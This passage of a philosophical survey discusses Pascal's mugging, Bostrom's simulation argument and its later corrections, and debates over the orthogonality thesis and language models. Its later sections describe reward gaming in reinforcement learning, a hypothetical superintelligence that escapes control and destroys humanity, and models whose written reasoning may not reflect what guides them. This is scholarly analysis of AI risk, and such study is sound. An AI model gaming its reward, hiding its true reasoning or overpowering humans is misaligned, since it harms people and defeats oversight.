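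Pascal could instead ignore very small probabilities, say those below one in a million. But an airline that followed this rule would ignore a fault that causes a crash once in two million flights, even if it could guard against the fault for £1 per flight. Over two million flights, it would have a 63% chance of at least one crash. The airline could apply the threshold to all its flights together, but then the answer would depend on how one groups decisions, and a person who expected to meet a billion muggers would have to take them seriously.

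One solution to Yudkowsky's version is to commit yourself to ignoring all threats, as a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, pointed out. This does not work for Bostrom's version, in which the mugger makes a generous offer. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continued the dialogue, adding a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. The problem does not depend on magic. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals only to plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it.

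### Three alternatives

Yudkowsky's mugger could have his powers only if our world were a computer simulation. Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) had already given an argument that makes this possibility harder to dismiss. It appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, not in *Analysis*.

Bostrom assumed that a computer would have experiences if it copied the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, whereas Ziff had denied that something not alive could be conscious. An *ancestor simulation* is a simulation of a civilisation's own history that contains conscious people, and a *posthuman civilisation* is one advanced enough to run them. Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human mental history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. Simulating the surroundings would add little to this, because a simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth and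 fill in microscopic details only when someone looked. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate our whole history in a millionth of a second or less.

Bostrom concluded that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
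3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *q* the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and *n* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. On average there are then *pqn* simulated histories for every real one, which gives:

fraction of people who are simulated = *pqn* / (*pqn* + 1)

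If *p* and *q* are each only 1% and *n* is a million, *pqn* is 100 and the fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. Since *n* could be enormous, the fraction is close to 1 unless *p* or *q* is close to zero. For *q* to be that small, nearly all advanced civilisations and nearly all the rich individuals in them would have to abstain. Harris defends this alternative in a later *Analysis* paper, *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*.

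Bostrom added that if we knew what fraction of people were simulated, our credence that we are simulated should equal that fraction. Elga's indifference principle applies to positions that feel exactly alike. Bostrom extended it to people whose experiences differ, provided the differences give no clue about who is simulated. He compared being simulated to having a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If 60% of people have the stretch and you have not taken a test for it, your credence that you have it should be 60%.

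### Brueckner's objections

Anthony Brueckner responded in *Analysis* with a three-page paper, *The Simulation Argument Again* (2008). He took Bostrom to be arguing that we should believe we are simulated, partly because simulated people would run simulations of their own. Brueckner thought this was a confusion, because a simulated person who seems to build a computer has not really built anything, just as a brain in a vat that seems to build another brain in a vat has not. According to *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024), he also held that we cannot tell how probable it is that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people.

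Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, replied that he had argued only that at least one of the three alternatives is true. He had never argued that we are simulated, and thought we probably are not. He had also written that simulated civilisations "may" run simulations, but Brueckner quoted him as saying they "will". These nested simulations might not increase the total, since they would all use the same computers at the bottom level of reality.

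On the main point, Bostrom replied that a program on a simulated computer really runs, unlike one in a dream, because the physical machine underneath carries out every step. Programmers use such virtual machines all the time. His reply seems right if the correct computation is enough for consciousness, an assumption Brueckner did not challenge. In any case, the formula does not require simulations inside simulations.

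Brueckner's doubt about the probabilities is harder to answer. If it is correct, the three alternatives could still be the only possibilities, but we would not know how likely we are to be simulated. Bostrom (2025) writes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that there is no very strong evidence for or against any of the three, so each should get some non-negligible probability. He gives a "substantial probability" to our being simulated and usually declines to name a figure.

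Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objected that the argument requires us to trust physics about what computers can do while assuming we have no good evidence that our own hands are real. If we are simulated, the physics we observe may not hold outside the simulation. In his FAQ, Bostrom replies to such objections that if we are not simulated, our evidence is sound and the argument works, and if we are, the third alternative is true. But Birch had pointed out that being simulated does not imply the third alternative, because our simulators might have only enough computing power to run a few simulations.

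Thomas avoids this difficulty by first supposing that we are *not* simulated. We can then use ordinary evidence to estimate how many simulated people there will be for each unsimulated one. He proves, from a principle of indifference much like Bostrom's, that the odds that we are simulated are at least the average of this estimate. For example, if you think there is a 1% chance of a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, and a 99% chance of none, the average is 10,000, so the odds that you are simulated are at least 10,000 to 1.

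As in Pascal's mugging, the argument depends on a small chance of a huge number, and one can again resist it by lowering the chance. Someone with a credence of 1/3 that simulated people outnumber real ones by a million to one, and 2/3 that there are no simulated people, can keep their credence in being simulated at about 1/3. But they must then be very confident that, if we are not simulated, our descendants will not run simulations on that scale, since they must put the chance at only about one in two million.

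### The flaw in the formula

In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki reported a mistake in the original formula that nobody had noticed for years. An ancestor simulation covers only the period before a civilisation becomes posthuman, and the formula works only if civilisations that run simulations have about as many people in that period as those that do not.

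If 99 of 100 equally large civilisations become posthuman and run 10 simulations each, there are 990 simulated histories and 100 real ones, so about 91% of people are simulated, as the formula predicts. But if the one civilisation that never becomes posthuman is 10,000 times larger than each of the others, the formula still gives 91%, while the true share is about 9%. In that case nearly every civilisation becomes posthuman and all of those run simulations, yet most people are real, so all three alternatives are false.

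| The 100 civilisations | Real people | Simulated people | Share simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, 10 simulations each by 99 of them | 100 | 990 | 91% |
| The one that runs none is 10,000 times larger | 10,099 | 990 | 9% |
| The same, but 1 million simulations each | 10,099 | 99,000,000 | 99.99% |
| As in the second row, but counting one person per history | 100 | 990 | 91% |

*The first three rows count people in multiples of an ordinary civilisation's population.*

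The third row shows how the first repair works. If posthuman civilisations run astronomical numbers of simulations, a difference in size between civilisations matters only if it is astronomical too. Bostrom and Kulczycki therefore assumed that the difference is not astronomical, and used a factor of one million as an example. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If civilisations that run simulations are roughly that big, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion people each to violate the assumption. A steady population of 20 billion would take some 100 million years to reach that total, which seems long enough for a species either to die out or to become posthuman.

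The second repair was to count only people in our position in history. They ranked everyone by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, and imagined someone whose rank is 1 billion. No history can contain more than one such person, so an enormous civilisation gets no more weight than a small one, as in the last row of the table. This repair has three conditions. A substantial fraction of the histories that lead to simulations must contain someone in our position. Other histories must not contain vastly more such people. And we must have no further evidence that we are real. We would have such evidence if, for example, simulators shut down every simulated civilisation that failed to develop its own simulations within a few years of its first one-megahertz processor.

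### Wehr's corrections

R. Dustin Wehr tried to write both repairs out in formal logic and found errors in each, which he described in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* (2017).

In the first repair, Bostrom and Kulczycki said that civilisations without many simulations could be up to a million times larger than the others. But their proof limited this size ratio to *N* divided by a million, where *N* is the number of simulations that counts as "significant". They needed *N* to be at least 9,900, and at 9,900 the limit is about 0.01. Their proof therefore covered only cases in which the civilisations without many simulations are about 100 times smaller than the others.

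With the limit they intended, *N* has to be about a trillion. Suppose that one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman and that one in 100 of those runs *N* simulations. For each civilisation that does so, there are 9,999 others, and each may be a million times larger. Together they contain about 10 billion times as many people. Simulated people make up 99% of everyone only if they outnumber the real ones by 99 to 1, which takes roughly 990 billion simulations. Wehr's general condition is:

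*N* > *dk*₃(*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₁*k*₂) + *k*₃

Here *d* is the largest allowed difference in average size, and *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ set how strictly one reads the alternatives. All three are 99 in this example. A *k*₁ of 99 means that 99 civilisations fail to become posthuman for each one that succeeds.

A posthuman civilisation could easily run a trillion simulations. On Bostrom's highest estimate of the computation required, one planet-sized computer could run them in about twelve days. But the second alternative now becomes the claim that almost no posthuman civilisation runs a trillion simulations, which is much less surprising than the claim that almost none runs a significant number. Wehr thought the original argument had seemed impressive partly because it used vague terms like "significant number".

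He found two errors in the second repair. First, it requires only that people in our position be reasonably common in histories that lead to simulations. They might be far more common in other histories, so the argument has to compare the two. Second, a birth rank leaves out relevant evidence. We know, for example, that several countries have nuclear weapons that could destroy civilisation. If people with that knowledge live mostly in civilisations that die out early, we are less likely to be simulated than our birth rank alone suggests.

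Wehr's simplest corrected version avoids the huge numbers by concluding that we are "probably simulated", where Bostrom and Kulczycki had "almost certainly". It assumes that some civilisations become posthuman, that more than half of those run at least 200 simulations, and that people in our position are no more common in the histories of civilisations that don't run that many than in the histories of those that do. (Wehr's plain-English statement reverses this last comparison, but his theorem requires it in this direction.) It follows that either humanity has at least a 99% chance of being destroyed before it becomes posthuman, or we are more likely than not simulated. Two hundred simulations are enough because, if the chance of destruction is below 99%, there are fewer than 199 civilisations that don't run 200 simulations for each one that does, so there are fewer than 200 real people in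 our position for every 200 simulated ones.

Wehr suspected that most posthuman civilisations would run fewer than 200 simulations, because rich people would gain little from them and most others would be horrified at recreating all the torture in human history. That would defeat this version of the argument, which fails if only half of the posthuman civilisations stay below 200. The argument is harder to escape if 99 in 100 must run fewer than *N*, but *N* then rises to 10,000. On Bostrom's estimates, a planet-sized computer could still run that many in about a hundredth of a second. Wehr replied that most of the effort would go into building the first realistic simulation. But a civilisation that had already built one could run it another 9,999 times with little extra effort, so the argument still has some force against anyone who expects even a few civilisations to build one.

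## Simulated civilisations, superintelligence and language models, 2023 to 2026

Wehr suspected that most advanced civilisations would choose to run few ancestor simulations. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris gives them a selfish reason to abstain, since running a simulation might cause their own world to be switched off. If nearly all of them see this, the second of Bostrom's three alternatives is true, and we have much less reason to think that we are simulated. Harris was arguing against fairly high estimates of the probability that we are, including about 20% in a 2005 essay by Bostrom and about 25% in a 2022 book by Chalmers.

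### Simulations inside simulations

Harris numbers the levels, starting with base reality at level 0. People there run simulations at level 1, whose inhabitants may run simulations at level 2, and so on. If every civilisation up to level 2 runs ten simulations, there are 1,000 histories at level 3 and only 111 on all the lower levels combined. So if we are simulated, we are probably not near base reality.

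If we lived at a higher level of simulation, perhaps we would have noticed, since programming errors and shortages of computing power should cause more glitches there. Harris assumes that nobody has seen any. But the number of worlds also grows with each level. If each level has ten times as many worlds as the one below, and the share without glitches halves each time, the number of glitch-free worlds still grows fivefold. Harris doubts that anyone can estimate the real rates.

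The levels cannot continue for ever, because the computers at level 0, base reality, run every simulation. If people at level 2 start a simulation and those computers run out of capacity, the failure that ends an experiment for someone at level 0 may destroy the world of everyone at levels 1 and 2.

Harris takes this danger from Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), where Greene compares it with asking a computer to simulate itself, including the simulation it is running. The program would never finish, and programmers usually terminate such programs. Simulators could instead change the simulated physics so that computers don't work, or make the simulated people lose interest in running simulations. But a historian who wants to know what caused the First World War needs simulations with realistic physics and psychology, so these changes could make the results useless.

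A civilisation could be in danger even if its own simulation stayed well within the limits. Harris points out that its simulated people might start another simulation that exhausts the computers. People at a lower level might also protect themselves by shutting down any simulation whose inhabitants start running simulations of their own.

Greene quotes Bostrom as saying that we could be highly confident that we are simulated if we were about to switch on our own ancestor simulations. Harris notes that success would also be some evidence that we are not simulated, because an attempt in base reality cannot fail for lack of power in a computer simulating us. Suppose that each civilisation in base reality runs a million simulations and terminates every one whose people try to run their own. Anyone about to start a simulation is then almost certainly simulated, but anyone who starts one and survives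 is in base reality. Survival does not show this if simulators allow further levels of simulation. Harris therefore thinks that success would be neutral evidence unless we had some reason to expect one kind of simulator rather than the other.

### Would everyone abstain?

One might doubt that advanced civilisations would be so careful, since humans have built nuclear weapons and kept warming the climate. Harris replies that these are largely failures of collective action, in which each country gains by carrying on regardless of what the others do, whereas everyone has their own reason to avoid ending their world. He also thinks a civilisation able to run such simulations would understand the risk, and that its long survival is some evidence that it takes such risks seriously.

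He thinks cheaper computing would not make simulation safe, because discoveries made inside a simulation may reveal little about the computers outside it, and no finite supply of computing power can support endless levels of simulation. He says his argument does not rule out simpler simulations, since those without conscious inhabitants need far less computing power and cannot lead to further levels of simulated people.

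Harris's comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out that a single laboratory could endanger its whole world, so the risk depends on the least cautious laboratory. Greene considers whether simulation might become easy enough for individuals to do, and replies that the same could happen with any technology capable of destroying a civilisation. Civilisations must either learn to control such technologies or die out, and if nearly all die out, Bostrom's first alternative is true. But running a simulation does not destroy a civilisation in base reality, so a reckless one there survives and can run as many more as it likes.

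Even a few such civilisations could create most of the people who ever live. Suppose one civilisation in 100 becomes posthuman, and one in 10,000 of those ignores the danger and runs a billion simulations. In Bostrom's formula, *pqn* is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000, so about 99.9% of people are simulated. Terminating simulations when their inhabitants start running their own would not reduce this share, since people like us live before that stage.

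Another problem with the argument is that if every civilisation abstains from running simulations, nobody is simulated, so there is no danger and no reason to abstain. Greene examined this problem through an invented computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that would simulate her past life millions of times. The program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Margaret cannot tell whether she is the original or a simulation.

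Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it a value of 0. If *p* is her credence that running the program would end her life, running it has an expected utility of (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. She should therefore run it only if *p* is below 1/2. But her decision is evidence about what the original Margaret decided. If she runs the program, the original probably did too, and she is almost certainly one of the copies. If she doesn't run it, there are probably no copies.

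Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what they should expect if they perform it, tell Margaret not to run the program. If she is a causal decision theorist, she has the same trouble as with Bostrom's Metapredictor, because the surer she is that she won't run the program, the safer it looks to run it.

Abstaining becomes more stable as the stakes rise. If losing one's world is a million times as bad as running the simulation is good, running it is a mistake unless the chance of termination is below about one in a million. Civilisations could then keep abstaining even if they thought they were very unlikely to be simulated. But they could hold that view on reflection only if simulators were extremely rare. In the example where each simulator runs a billion simulations, only about one posthuman civilisation in 10 trillion could run them.

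Greene observes that reckless or irrational simulators would remove the instability, since Margaret might then be simulated whatever she decided. Civilisations would then have a lasting reason for fear, but these simulators could also create most of the people who ever live. Harris's argument therefore works only if reckless simulators are common enough to frighten other civilisations but too rare to have much effect on the number of simulated people.

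Harris argues only that it is premature to give a relatively high probability to the hypothesis that we are simulated, not that the hypothesis is false. He finds it ironic that his case against it relies on nobody being able to rule it out. He has found a good reason for many civilisations to abstain from running simulations, but his conclusion follows from the formula only if nearly all of them abstain.

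### Intelligence without morals

Harris's simulators are careful because they want to survive. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) asks whether an extremely intelligent machine would have to be good. He defends Bostrom's 2012 *orthogonality thesis* that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something wanted for its own sake, unlike money, which people want for what it can buy. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are.

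In Bostrom's best-known example, a *superintelligence*, a machine vastly more intelligent than any human, has the sole goal of maximising the number of paperclips. It turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. Nobody would need to worry about this if a superintelligence necessarily had good goals.

One reason to expect good goals is that moral reasoning is a kind of reasoning, and intelligent people tend to reason better. In a summary of his paper for the blog New Work in Philosophy, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great 20th-century scientists supported the Nazis.

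Müller and Cannon (2021) argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would escape our control, they mean general intelligence like ours, but much more of it. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. Yet a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. A machine that far surpassed us in every domain should be able to do the same.

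In 2020, Peter Railton suggested, partly on the basis of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. If so, a machine that became highly intelligent would normally become moral as well.

Dung replies that these objections confuse being able to answer moral questions with caring about the answers. A paperclip maximiser might write better ethics papers than any human. It might also be able to reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change that goal, since the change would usually lead to fewer paperclips. Similarly, if you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to become someone who might join the other side.

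Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, had given much the same reply, but with an exception. In the exception, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser will agree, because that leads to more paperclips.

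People sometimes change their final goals, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would not. He suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause above food. The suggestion also risks making the thesis true by definition, if any goal that someone gives up is then said not to have been final. Häggström had given a biologist that kind of answer, and admitted that it was somewhat circular. Dung's other suggestion, that human goals may depend on reasoning in a way that a machine's do not, is more plausible, but it needs evidence about how machines get their goals.

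His reply works better against Müller and Cannon than against Railton. A machine that already cares only about paperclips has no reason to change, but Railton was discussing what a machine would come to care about while it was learning. Dung points out that Railton's view is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that an immoral superintelligence is possible. He accepts that the view would still undermine the argument that AI could destroy humanity, since a superintelligence with bad goals would be very unlikely.

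### Moral knowledge and motivation

The other objection to the thesis comes from *metaethics*, the study of what morality is and how we could know about it. Häggström had pointed out in an earlier paper that three claims would together make a superintelligence moral:

- Moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective moral truths.
- A sufficiently intelligent being can know those truths.
- Moral internalism is true, meaning that sincerely judging an act to be morally required brings with it a reason or motivation to do it.

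Häggström doubts that all three hold and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". But each claim has serious defenders. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% favoured anti-realism. Internalism was favoured by 41.18%, and externalism, which denies that moral judgement must bring motivation, by 44.80%. The survey had no question on moral scepticism, but Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates.

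The argument depends on both realism and internalism. If metaethicists' views on the two were independent, these figures would mean that about 27% favoured both. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to be externalists.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements necessarily motivate people only if they are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and that this motivation can be outweighed by other motives. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, or might have stronger competing motives. Dung grants his opponents the strong version anyway.

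His answer concerns the *amoralist*, someone who understands moral theory very well but is unmoved by it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and never feels any motivation to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist. They say that when she tells herself "I ought to keep my promise", she is not making a genuine moral judgement. She may be using "ought" only to report what other people would call her duty.

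Strong internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how an intelligent being will behave. It allows that a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing was wrong, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

If we define superintelligence to include surpassing us at genuine moral judgement, strong internalism would guarantee a superintelligence some moral motivation. But that definition would only change which machines we call superintelligent. A machine with all the other abilities and no moral motivation could be just as dangerous. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were better than us in a few strategically important areas.

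A perfectly moral superintelligence might still destroy humanity. Häggström discusses the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this morality might convert all matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be far from the best design. Bostrom had suggested a compromise that would devote almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure and leave humanity the Milky Way.

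### Rewards and goals

Dung finds some positive support for the orthogonality thesis in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of some reward as it can. The designers choose the reward, and they can train a system to excel at collecting almost any kind. When the reward is the score in a video game, for instance, systems often find ways to score without playing the game as intended, and may end up moving in circles indefinitely. They are very good at getting the reward, even when the resulting behaviour is pointless.

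Dung admits that this may not hold for a superintelligence. Perhaps only certain rewards can produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex problems, which would limit the goals such a machine could have. The argument may also fail for systems trained in other ways. Some philosophers hold that a system trained only on examples of correct answers cannot have goals at all.

He also assumes that a system's final goal is whatever its reward measures, which is open to question. Suppose designers reward a robot for fetching a ball that is always at the end of a corridor. The robot may have learned to fetch balls, or only to go to the ends of corridors, and it would behave the same way in training. This makes a system's goals harder to know, but gives no reason to expect them to be good.

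Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a more complicated training process. A *large language model* first learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a vast collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good conversation and adjust it to favour responses that people rank highly for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its training therefore includes moral standards, unlike training based on a video-game score.

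The survey also covers Patrick Butlin's 2025 argument that many agents built on language models pursue goals, because they learn from feedback which actions help achieve them. On his view, most of these agents still lack desires in a fuller sense, because their designers specify their goals and the agents do not develop a coherent set of their own. Butlin's argument supports Dung's claim that a system's goals can come from outside its reasoning, but it fits less well with the paperclip maximiser, whose single goal governs everything it does.

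A language model that gives good moral advice might still resemble the amoralist. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show what guides them. Millière and Buckner cite experiments from 2025 in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct. Models could even do better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. These findings concern problem-solving and not moral conduct, but they are a reason not to assume that a model acts on the moral reasoning it writes down.

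### Language models and consciousness

*Analysis* seems to have played little part in the debate about whether language models understand, believe or feel anything. Millière and Buckner's survey covers these questions, as well as whether the models mean what they write, and cites seven papers from the journal *Inquiry* but none from *Analysis*. The survey is selective, so *Analysis* may still have published work on the subject between 2023 and 2026.

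According to the survey, some philosophers argue that consciousness depends on the detailed workings of living, metabolising bodies, which may be impossible to reproduce in silicon. Their position resembles Ziff's view of robots, though Ziff based his on how words are used.
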